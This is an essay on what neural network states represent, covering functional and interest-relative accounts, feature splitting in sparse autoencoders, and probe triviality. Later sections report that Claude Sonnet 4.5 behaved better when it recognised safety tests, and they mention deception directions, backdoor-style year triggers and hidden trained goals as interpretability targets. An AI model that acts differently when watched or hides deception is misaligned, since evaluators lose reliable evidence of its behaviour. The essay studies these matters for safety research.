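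Shea also has a way to choose whether a toad's internal state represents "food" or "small, dark, moving object". On his account, a state represents the condition whose relation to it explains the system's success without an intermediate step. Responding to small, dark, moving objects feeds the toad only because those objects are usually food, so this criterion favours "food". Frances Egan objects that the choice among explanations depends partly on the explainer's interests.

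All theories based on history have a strange consequence for "Swampman", a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a living person. No selection or learning has shaped Swampman, so its states have no functions and represent nothing. Shea accepts this, but adds that its states would acquire functions as Swampman learned and survived.

The commenter on the LessWrong dialogue rejects the appeal to history altogether, because someone who takes a comet for a star is mistaken even if the difference never mattered to any ancestor's survival. A defender of Shea could answer that people learn to tell comets from stars, and that learning is itself a source of functions. But this answer works only if the person has had relevant feedback.

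### What training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network resembles natural selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss, much as natural selection keeps the traits that increase fitness. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They see no reason why this difference should matter, because both processes set a standard of success.

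Training also affects the idle summing neuron in the alarm network differently from the one that drives the alarm. As long as the idle neuron's connection to the alarm has a weight of zero, its incoming weights make no difference to the loss, and training leaves them unchanged. The usefulness of tracking the number of lit lamps therefore cannot explain why this neuron tracks it.

However, every weight that training adjusts has the function of lowering the loss, so this function can't give different states different contents. We also need to know how each state helps to lower the loss. In *pretraining*, the first stage of a language model's training, the loss rewards only the prediction of the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could be a means to predicting text, in reply to a sceptic who might infer that the model's states represent only text. For example,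 some grasp of physics helps in predicting the next word of a physics textbook.

This shows only that a state of a language model could represent the world. A particular state might instead track what textbooks say about gravity, which would be just as useful as tracking gravity itself, as long as the textbooks are right.

When a writer believes something false, a model can predict the next word better from that belief than from the truth. On a website for people who believe the Earth is flat, the most likely word after "The Earth is" is "flat", and pretraining rewards a model for predicting it. Pretraining can therefore favour states that track what the writer believes, even where this differs from the truth.

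Later training can change this. Developers usually then train a language model on ratings of its answers, and most raters would mark down the answer "flat". Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that the stages of training have different objectives, which makes it harder to say what a model's states are for. She also cites an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that the later stage encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world and not just text.

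Suppose a model already has a state that distinguishes widely accepted statements from rejected ones, and later training on ratings strengthens the state's influence on the model's answers because this makes them more accurate. On an account like Shea's, the state could then come to represent truth, even if its activity hardly changes. But the ratings reward whatever the raters approve of, so where the raters share a false belief, training would favour a state that tracks their opinion over one that tracks the truth. If the later training does not affect how the model uses the state, next-token prediction still explains the state.

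Language models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Harding considers it unclear whether this is the kind of learning that gives a system a task function.

If functions depend on history, nobody can determine what a state represents from the finished weights alone. The LessWrong dialogue accepts that interpretability researchers would then have to study what training optimised a vector to do, as well as when it is active. The toad's ancestors are gone, but a developer can keep the training data and copies of the network from every stage of training, so these researchers are better placed than biologists to study the relevant history.

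### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Harding avoids the question of history by letting the researcher specify the task. Her proposal is that a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

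She offers these as building blocks that different theories could share, not as a complete definition. Interpretability researchers have begun to adopt them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a version of them to say what a representation is.

A probe can show that the first criterion is met. Its average loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. The mutual information between the property and the activations is therefore at least the entropy of the property minus the probe's loss. For the pictures at the stable, the entropy is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.45 bits would prove that the neuron carries at least 0.55 bits about horses. Showing that the second criterion is met requires an intervention that removes the information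 and makes the system worse at the task in the way we would expect.

Harding illustrates the third with an imaginary example. The language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes only the relevant activations, so that they indicate a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. In general, a state misrepresents a property if correcting the state would improve the output.

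Yetman proposes four conditions. An internal state of a system represents a feature if:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use this information to guide its behaviour towards the feature.
- **Behaviour:** using the information enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature.
- **Role:** the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

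Yetman illustrates the four conditions with a map of Toronto. If someone could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, its information about streets would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver's behaviour has nothing to do with that ink, so the map does not represent it. Yetman claims that meeting all four conditions is enough for representation, and leaves open whether every representation must meet them.

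### Testing the stable gate

Suppose the neuron at the stable controls a motor that opens the gate, and the network's job is to let horses in and keep cows out.

| Condition | What we check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information (both) | Does the neuron carry information about horses? | Yes, 0.61 bits |
| Use (Harding) | If we erase the information, does the gate stop distinguishing horses from cows? | Yes |
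| Misrepresentation (Harding) | If we switch the neuron off when it fires at a cow, does the gate do better? | Yes, it keeps the cow out |
| Exploitability (Yetman) | If we switch the neuron on in an empty yard, does the gate open as if for a horse? | Yes |
| Behaviour (Yetman) | Does the gate still open for horses in the rain, or of an unfamiliar breed? | Yes, we may suppose |
| Role (Yetman) | Is the neuron part of the mechanism that opens the gate? | Yes |

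So the neuron represents horses on both accounts. But it also meets Yetman's four conditions for representing "horse, or cow at night". It carries more information about that property than about horses, and the gate opens in exactly those cases. His conditions therefore don't solve the disjunction problem. This is a limited failure, because he aims to show that language models have representations and is explicitly neutral about what they represent.

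Harding's test for misrepresentation gives a more definite answer. The corrections that improve the gate's performance are those that make the neuron's activity match the presence of horses. If the farmer also wants the cows to come in at night, the network and its behaviour stay the same. But switching the neuron off would now leave a cow outside when it should be indoors, so relative to this job the neuron's activation was not a mistake.

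What the neuron represents therefore depends on its job, which the wiring does not determine. For Harding, the researcher decides which task to study. For Shea, the job would depend on whether training penalised the network for opening the gate to cows at night. If no cow appeared at night during training, the feedback would have been the same for both jobs, and the content would remain somewhat indeterminate. Shea could argue that only the correlation with horses explains the network's success in training, but the correlation with large animals other than cows would explain it equally well.

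### One task or many?

Harding's criteria test whether a state represents something relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that tying representation to one task leaves out too much. Having a map of Toronto explains why someone can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also why she can get from any part of the city to any other. A claim about just one of these journeys would miss what makes the map useful.

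That describes maps well, but a state inside a network may not be so versatile. Suppose the network at the stable also orders hay according to the number of horses, but counts them with a different neuron. If we say without qualification that the gate neuron represents horses, someone might expect that switching it on would increase the hay order, and it would not. It is safer to begin with a claim about one task and extend it as interventions on other tasks succeed.

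Yetman also rejects the requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Harding includes it because she wants representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that an accurate representation can lead to failure, and an inaccurate one to success, depending on how the system uses it. Two more maps illustrate this. One is accurate, but the driver holds it upside down, so he reliably goes the wrong way. The other is correct only about the highways, but its owner drives only on highways and always arrives.

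These examples show that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. But Harding's criterion excludes only representations that cannot be wrong, and the examples don't show that such representations are possible. The second map is wrong about most of the city. The first example also depends on the printed map having a meaning its maker gave it, however the driver holds it. No one gave the states inside a network a meaning in this way, so if every later layer treated a certain state as "south", there would be little reason to insist that it really meant "north".

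Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue. But someone who knows that it is raining could have been in the same internal state if the rain had just stopped, and that state would then have been a false belief. Interpretability researchers study the internal state, which can be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) agrees with Yetman to the extent that it treats Harding's third criterion as redundant for deciding when a language model's states count as beliefs.

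### Carried, usable and used

Ramsey thought researchers should use the word "representation" more sparingly. Baker and colleagues argue that different kinds of research need different notions of representation, and they distinguish three.

On the least demanding account, any state that carries information is a representation. This lets researchers compare the mathematical properties of two networks' activations without first agreeing on what either network represents. The account's main weakness is that it can't explain mistakes. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image may at first reach to the left for a cup on the right. Their visual system carries as much information about the cup as before, so a lack of information doesn't explain the error.

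On the second notion, a representation carries information that is useful for the system's goals, in a format that the system could plausibly use. Researchers often test the format with a linear probe, on the assumption that the next layer or brain area can use whatever information the probe can extract. This notion helps explain what the layers of a network achieve, because processing an image can't add information about its contents and usually loses some, but it can make the rest easier to use.

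For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the system itself uses the information. An engineer who adapts a trained network to a new task needs it to contain the right information in a convenient form, even if the original network didn't use that information. The same is partly true of devices that let people control a robotic arm with their brain activity, although experiments on monkeys suggest that the activity patterns that work best are those the brain already produces.

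The second notion also allows for mistakes, if we assume something about the system's goals. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area known for responding to faces responded the same way to these outlets. Its activity would carry information about "face or outlet". If we assume that the area's job is to recognise other people, its response to an outlet is an error. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the second notion provides no way to settle disagreements about what the job is.

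The third notion requires that the system use the state, so the evidence for it has to be causal. For example, electrically stimulating the face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition while leaving other visual abilities intact. This is the notion to use when finding out how a system works or which of its states caused an error. Harding's and Yetman's accounts are both of this kind. A successful probe on its own supports only the first two notions.

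Even the third notion misses some representations. Someone may memorise a phrase in a foreign language by its sound, without knowing what it means. Until they begin to learn the language, the memory has little effect on how they respond to its speakers, so a researcher who looked only for states in use would overlook it. Knowing what a state causes also doesn't settle what it represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain triggers its strike at prey, but they still debate whether the activity there represents food or small moving objects.

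In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which notion of representation they used in their thinking and which they used in their publications. Some used a less demanding notion in their publications than in their thinking, and nobody did the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result suggests that some researchers care about how a system uses information while publishing evidence only that the information is there.

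If a representation must be useful or in use, it must have a user. Baker and colleagues use "user" to mean only the process that takes the state as input and performs the task. In the stable example, the user is the motor that opens the gate. A state can have several users. A baby's discomfort makes it cry, and for its parents the same state can stand for a need for help. Likewise, a developer could connect the horse neuron to a burglar alarm without changing the neuron's effect on the gate.

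### What behaviour contributes

On a functional account, a system's behaviour is evidence about its internal states and also part of what representations are meant to explain. We need to know what the system reliably achieves, and which outcomes count as success, before we can ask which internal states make that success possible.

We have not yet settled whether the alarm network's summing neuron represents the number of lit lamps or the total amount of light. Suppose we turn on a single lamp at 160 per cent of its normal brightness. The neuron reaches 1.6, above the threshold of 1.5, and the alarm sounds. The neuron has misrepresented the scene if the alarm's job is to sound when at least two lamps are on, but it is right if the alarm's job is to warn of too much light. The response is the same in either case, so we also need to know what the network was built or trained to do.

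Behaviour can also help rule out candidate contents. Frogs reportedly strike at cardboard cutouts that have only the general shape and movement of a worm. Baker and colleagues note that this naturally suggests frogs detect prey using only features that the cutouts share with real worms. The inference assumes that frogs process cardboard and worms in the same way, which is always somewhat uncertain when the stimuli are unnatural.

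An observer can establish one of Yetman's last two conditions, that a system behaves robustly in relation to some feature, from behaviour alone. The other, that a particular state plays a role in that behaviour, depends on the mechanism. The three versions of the alarm network behave alike and may all have been built for the same job, but the count controls the alarm in only one of them.

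## Interest-relative accounts: content as part of the explainer's description

On functional accounts, whether the neuron at the stable gate represents horses or "horses, or cows at night" depends on its job. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, doubts that facts about a system can ever settle this. She thinks the neuron's activity is real, but that what it represents depends partly on what the person describing it wants to explain.

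On this *interest-relative* account of content, the facts rule out most interpretations of a system's states, and we choose among the rest according to our purposes. For example, we could interpret the states as representing share prices only if they followed the market, which would require a causal connection or an extraordinary coincidence.

### Vehicles, functions and glosses

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan starts with a device that adds. Two rules connect its physical states to arithmetic. The first groups physical states into vehicles, so that slightly different voltages, for example, count as the same numeral. The second, an interpretation map, assigns a number to each vehicle. The device adds if being in the states for 2 and 3 causes it to enter the state for 5, and likewise for other numbers.

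Egan's *theory proper* specifies the mathematical function that a system computes, the steps it follows and the vehicles involved. It also includes facts about the system's normal surroundings, such as which external things reliably correlate with which vehicles. Everyday contents like "edge" or "fly" belong instead to a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability it explains, such as seeing where things are. The gloss also helps researchers keep track of what the system is doing and lets them sort its results into accurate and mistaken ones.

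In her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan also gives a practical justification for attributing mathematical content. She sees little point in asking whether a mechanism that subtracts vectors "really" represents them. Describing it as representing vectors is justified if that captures how the mechanism's causes and effects are organised.

### One unit, three descriptions

Egan's main example comes from the vision scientist David Marr. An early stage of vision takes in the light intensity at each point of an image, *I*, and computes a filter known as the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

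∇²(*G* ∗ *I*)

*G* averages each point with its neighbours to reduce noise, and ∇² measures how the slope of the brightness changes. The result passes through zero where the brightness changes fastest.

A simpler unit illustrates Egan's point. It receives the brightness of four neighbouring points, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a scale from 0 to 100, and outputs (*c* + *d*)/2 − (*a* + *b*)/2. The rest of the network treats any output above 30 as a detection. We can describe the unit as measuring a difference in brightness, as detecting edges (abrupt changes of brightness in the image), or as detecting the boundaries of objects.

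| Scene | Brightness | Output | Right about the difference? | Right about edges? | Right about object boundaries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cup, dark wall | 10, 10, 90, 90 | 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow on a white wall | 40, 40, 90, 90 | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shading on a smooth ball | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Grey cat on a grey sofa | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

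The unit does the same thing under all three descriptions, but what counts as an error depends on the description. If a fault cut off the fourth input, the unit's output for the cup would fall from 80 to 35. That output would be wrong as a measure of the difference in brightness but still correct as a detection of an edge.

Suppose the unit is part of a robot that picks up cups. "Object boundary" is a convenient description for explaining how the robot finds the cups. "Edge" is better for investigating why it sometimes grabs at shadows, because shadows have edges too. An engineer could use the same unit on a series of temperatures to detect cold fronts, and would need only the formula. Similarly, Egan argues that the frog's internal state may represent flies if we want to explain the frog's place in its environment, and small dark moving things if we want to explain how its visual system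 works.

The theory proper can explain the robot's successes and failures. Abrupt changes in brightness usually occur at the boundaries of objects, so a robot that closes its gripper around them usually gets hold of something. It fails when the change is due to a shadow. If we add that the unit represents boundaries, we can call its response to the shadow a mistake, but we don't learn anything new about what the robot will do.

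### Does Shea's account need the same help?

Shea wants content to be a natural fact that does not depend on the interpreter, and he favours "food" as the content of the frog's state because the state's correlation with food explains the frog's success most directly. In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), Egan replies that flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the state, and that all three correlations are equally objective. In her view, the correlation with food seems more direct only because we have described the frog's task as getting nutrients. It gives us a simpler explanation, but the preference for simple explanations is a fact about theorists.

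Shea answers that explanations depend on objective relations in the world, which every science takes for granted. He could add that theorists did not simply choose to describe the frog's task as getting nutrients. Frogs that swallowed only small, dark, inedible pellets would have died out, whereas frogs that found nutritious food of another shape could have survived.

This is a good answer if the question is why the mechanism evolved, but biologists can ask other questions. Karen Neander studied how the toad's visual system works and concluded that the corresponding state in toads represents a moving, wormlike thing. Food that does not look like that does not activate the relevant cells. So the facts may determine the best content for a given question without determining which question to ask.

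Shea also argues that if Egan accepts all the facts he describes about functions, correlations and processing, then they disagree only about the word "representation". Egan denies this, because she holds that those facts explain success and failure without any mention of content. The dispute makes little difference to an experimenter, since both philosophers would look for the same correlations and causes.

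### Can vehicles be real if contents are not?

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that Egan's two claims fit together badly. Nobody, they argue, can tell which of a brain's signals are vehicles just by looking. Researchers look for a signal that varies with something of interest, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat the signal as representing it. They then revise their ideas of the vehicle and its content together. They may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's impulses rather than their rate, or that it is a whole population of cells. If content helps to identify the vehicle, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to include the vehicle in the theory but not the content. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either pragmatism about both or realism about both.

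Egan answers a similar argument about the location-sensitive cells in a rat's hippocampus. She accepts that content can guide the search for a mechanism, as when Marr used the name EDGE for a structure whose workings he had yet to specify. But she argues that once researchers know what makes a cell fire and how its firing affects later processing, the content label adds nothing of theoretical importance. Mace and Roskies grant that a finished theory might need only causal language, but they object to an account of science that leaves out how scientists arrive at that theory.

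Egan's answer works best if the finished causal account picks out a single set of vehicles, but the edge-detecting unit gives some reason to doubt this. If we say that the unit detects edges, the natural vehicle is a switch with two states, above 30 and below, whereas if we say that it measures differences in brightness, the vehicle is the exact output. Suppose one part of the network counts detections and another uses the exact output to judge contrast. Then both vehicles are real, because changing either would change what the network does, and nothing in the wiring makes one of them *the* vehicle. A realist can accept that there are many vehicles, but must admit that our interests affect which ones we talk about.

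### How Egan differs from Dennett

Egan and Dennett agree that evidence rules out most interpretations of a system but may leave more than one. They differ over what is real, which for Dennett is the pattern in the system's behaviour. On his view, a belief such as the chess program's belief about its queen need not correspond to any part of the system.

Egan holds that the vehicles and their causes and effects are real, whatever theorists say about them. For this reason, she says that her view differs from the usual kind of interpretivism, such as Dennett's. On her view, a theory that specifies no vehicles therefore makes no claim about representations. She thinks this is true of many models of perception that describe how an ideal observer would use Bayes' rule to infer shapes from light but do not say which internal states are the vehicles. Dennett could say that the alarm network with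 pair neurons takes account of how many lamps are on, but Egan would find no vehicle in it for the number.

Dennett and Egan also leave different things to the interpreter. Dennett lets the interpreter choose between interpretations of a whole agent that predict its behaviour about equally well. He expects the choice to narrow as a system gains more connections to the world, as his improved thermostat does. Egan leaves open the everyday content of a single vehicle, even when we know all its causes and effects. On her account, a more specific question narrows the choice.

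### Where interests come in

A claim that a network represents something involves at least three choices: which behaviour to explain, how to divide the network into parts, and which content to assign to a part. We can ask why the robot succeeds with cups or why it grabs at shadows. We can study single units in its network or treat a whole layer as one map of the scene. And we can describe a unit's output in terms of brightness, edges or objects.

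Choosing which behaviour to explain does not make the explanation subjective. Whether a unit contributes to grabbing shadows is a matter of fact, even if only a repair technician would want to know. It is harder to say whether the division of a system into parts is also independent of the explainer's interests, and most of the recent evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders.

### Feature splitting

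When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same network, several dictionary elements often replace one. In an early case from 2023, one element responded to base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three elements in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, although it is the candidate vehicle that splits. It is unclear whether the network itself has one vehicle for base64 or three.

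Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries would eventually yield a unique and complete list of elements that could not be broken down further. They used eight sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 elements, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They then inserted elements from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some elements improved the reconstruction of the network's activations by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others made it worse by duplicating information it already had.

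Even the larger dictionaries contained elements that could be broken down further. When Leask's team trained another sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's own directions, an element for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

The training method encourages such combinations. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six elements, one for each colour and shape, needs two active elements to describe a picture, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine elements, one for each combination, needs only one, such as "blue square". Training penalises active elements, so it favours the larger dictionary even if the network handles colour and shape separately. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) also argues that this kind of method inevitably splits a hierarchy of concepts.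 The splitting is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

A related effect is *absorption*, in which the element for a general concept is inactive on some instances of that concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a simple case. Suppose a layer's activation is *w*₁ for any animal, plus *w*₂ if the animal is a dog, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with the elements *w*₁ and *w*₁ + *w*₂ can reconstruct the activation for a cat or a dog with one active element. The activation's projection onto *w*₁ is 1 for both animals, but the "animal" element, *w*₁, is then active only for cats. Its inactivity for dogs therefore doesn't show that the network fails to class them as animals.

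How we divide a dictionary can also affect what role we assign to an element. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a network's weights to score how much each element contributes to certain computations. If one element's contribution is split among several, each gets a lower score, and all of them may fall below the threshold for having the role.

There may be a way to decide when to split that does not depend on anyone's task. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description, much as Dennett's test for real patterns does. Suppose 10 per cent of pictures contain something blue and 10 per cent contain a square, and compare two elements ("blue" and "square") with three ("blue only", "square only" and "both"). If we record separately whether each element is active, the average costs are:

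| How blue and square occur | Two elements | Three elements |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Together in 9 per cent of pictures | 0.94 bits | 0.60 bits |

The three-element dictionary always has fewer active elements on average, but it gives a shorter description only when blue and square tend to go together. This is a principled reason not to split in the first case. But the answer depends on which pictures we use and how we encode the elements, and the shortest description of a network's activations may not match how the network uses them.

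### One true decomposition, or many?

Researchers have often treated feature splitting as a problem because they assume that a network has one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the "One True Decomposition" and recommend *explanatory pluralism* instead, the view that science often needs different models for different purposes. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of the body. Similarly, someone who wants a model to stop writing base64 might use the single element, while someone studying how it handles digits would prefer the three. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

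Descriptions of a body in terms of organs and cells fit together because organs consist of cells, but some decompositions of a network make conflicting predictions. The biological comparison therefore makes pluralism look easier than it is. If a network handles colour separately from shape, changing one direction should change blue to red in its representations of squares, circles and triangles, but there is no reason to expect this if it has nine unrelated vehicles, one for each combination of colour and shape. An experiment could favour one description over the other, regardless of anyone's purposes.

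Some networks also divide more neatly than others, as Kumar and colleagues found with their two skull networks, and this difference does not depend on the observer.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same when the conditions change. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately may find different individual elements within roughly the same subspaces (sets of directions in activation space). The subspace may then be a fact about the network even if how we divide it is partly a choice.

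Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique description. They describe a 2023 paper that explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. A 2024 paper found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 paper offered a broader account that covered both. This could be progress towards a single answer, or a sign that careful explanations of the same network can differ for a long time.

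### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging research by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that indicate progress towards a larger goal, such as making future AI safe.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024 it had measured progress by how accurately a few active elements could reconstruct a network's activations, but it was unclear what a better score was useful for. The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. It still found the method useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

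Its main example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing safety tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

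Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) have since made a similar argument in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They propose judging interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

This is a view about which research to do, and it does not imply Egan's view of content. Someone could believe in one true decomposition and still think practical tasks are the best way to check progress towards it. The team also still seeks understanding. One of its proxy tasks is to discover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, so the right answer is known.

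In the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Leo Gao defends the older goal. He argues that a full understanding of a network could let researchers distinguish hypotheses that they cannot distinguish from its behaviour, such as whether it is scheming. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail on future models. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Nanda's team, on the other side, warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognises only thoughts like "I should lie now" could pass its test and miss real deception.

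### Does safety need facts that do not depend on interests?

Suppose an auditor finds a direction that is active when a model gives false answers about its own abilities. The auditor calls it a deception direction, while the company that wants to sell the model says it represents role-play. If content depends on the explainer's purposes, the company may seem entitled to its description. People who have to decide whether the model is safe need a firmer basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

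But once both sides state which behaviour they want to explain, which direction they mean and what they think it represents, their claims can be tested, and neither side controls the results. If the direction represents role-play, it should be active in harmless fiction and inactive when a user asks for plain facts. If it represents deception, the reverse is more likely. The company's engineers and the auditor will also get the same result if they run the same experiment to see whether deleting the direction reduces the number of false answers. We can ask some safety questions without mentioning content at all, such as whether a model will insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gives a certain year.

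This reply defends the result of an intervention, but not every conclusion drawn from it. Hu and colleagues point out that the same effect can fit several accounts of what a part does. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, yet the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. The immediate effect was due partly to the disturbance of other regions. Language models can also compensate for the loss of a component, to a degree that varies with the input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers had to consider whether the rise to 8 per cent was a side effect of changing the activations rather than a sign of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

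The choice of parts is a bigger problem when researchers find nothing. A search for deception in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could miss a vehicle that the dictionary splits, absorbs or leaves out. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting exactly what a search covered, for example that it found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of components, which is a much weaker claim than that the model has no such circuit.

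Interests also determine which experiments people run. How the cup-picking robot would behave in a room full of shadows is an objective fact, but its makers may never learn it if they test the robot only under even light.

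## When a mapping from states to meanings is too permissive

To find a computation inside a network, researchers need a mapping, which is a rule that assigns a meaning to each internal state. Their interests may reasonably affect which mapping they choose. But if they accept any mapping, finding one shows almost nothing about the network. Philosophers made this point about clocks and walls long before language models existed.

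### A clock that counts

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every machine with a finite number of states. In 1992 John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program. Both were attacking the idea that having a mind means running the right program, on the grounds that saying a brain runs a program explains little if a wall runs every program.

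For example, suppose the three-position wheel that moves one step for each 1 receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, one per minute, with an ordinary clock beside it.

| Clock | Latest input to the wheel | Position of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | none | 0 |
| 12:01 | 1 | 1 |
| 12:02 | 0 | 1 |
| 12:03 | 1 | 2 |
| 12:04 | 1 | 0 |

We can now declare that 12:00 and 12:04 mean "position 0", 12:01 and 12:02 mean "position 1", and 12:03 means "position 2". Under this mapping, the clock goes through the same sequence of states as the wheel, so it appears to have been counting 1s.

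The mapping fails for inputs that did not occur. If the second input had been 1, the wheel would have been in position 2 at 12:02. But the clock would still have shown 12:02, which maps to position 1.

In 1996 David Chalmers replied to Putnam that a mapping must also hold for the inputs and states that could have occurred, but he saw that this was not enough. Suppose we replace the clock with a tape recorder that stores every input. Each input history leaves a different tape, so we can map a tape to "position 0" if the number of 1s on it is divisible by three, and so on. This mapping is correct for every possible sequence, but the recorder doesn't count anything, and anyone who applies the mapping has to count the 1s. Similar mappings would make the recorder implement any other machine that reads the same inputs.

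Chalmers therefore treated a computation's state as having several components and required each to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, conclude that a stronger version of the triviality argument holds for neural networks even under such requirements.

### Probes that do their own computing

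A powerful probe can compute a property that the network itself does not compute. In the alarm network, the input layer holds the state of each of the three lamps, and no part of the network computes whether the number of lit lamps is odd. But a probe with its own hidden layer can learn to classify that number as odd or even from the input layer without error.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a *control task*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to output those tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe that got them right must have memorised them. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, while a nonlinear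 probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The nonlinear probe's success on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, although its accuracy was slightly higher.

Control tasks measure how well a probe memorises words, but not how well it can compute something new from the activations, which is what the odd-or-even probe does.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers should measure how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose you want to send someone the correct labels for a set of activations they already have. You send the first few labels in full, you both train the same probe on them, and you use its predictions to abbreviate the next batch. The message is shorter if the probe can learn the property from a few examples than if it has to memorise every case, even if its final accuracy is the same.

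*Usable information*, which Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in the same year, builds a limit on computing power into the definition of information:

I_V(activations → property) = H_V(property) − H_V(property | activations)

*V* is a family of allowed predictors. Each H_V is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in *V* can achieve, one without the activations and the other with them. If all eight lamp patterns are equally likely, the input layer carries 1 bit of usable information about whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even for a suitable nonlinear probe. It carries none for a linear probe that outputs probabilities, because such a probe can do no better than guess. Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next.

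These measures all leave researchers to decide how powerful the probe should be. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2022 that it should have the same form as the component that reads the layer. This removes that choice, but such a probe shows only what the component could extract, not what it does extract.

How easily a probe can read a property is also a poor guide to how much the property matters. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to report several properties of their inputs, some easy to compute and some hard. The networks learned both kinds well, but the easy properties accounted for much more of the variation in their hidden activations. A researcher who looked only for the largest patterns would have underestimated the hard properties, although they were just as important to the task. In later work, Lampinen's team gave the extreme example of homomorphic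 encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, and so use information that no simple probe could read.

### Swapping states under an unrestricted mapping

Interventions seem to avoid these problems because they test what the network does with a state. One way to organise them is *causal abstraction*. On this approach, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

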